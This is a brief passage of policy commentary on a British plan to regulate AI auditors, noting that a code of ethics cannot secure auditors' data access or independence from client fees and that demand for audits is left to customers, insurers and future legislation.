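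Starting with the auditors makes sense while testing methods are changing, because a skilled auditor can adopt a better test as soon as it appears. But a code of ethics cannot give auditors access to a company's data or end their dependence on its fees. The British plan also does not require developers to hire auditors, so demand will depend on customers, insurers and whatever Parliament later requires.
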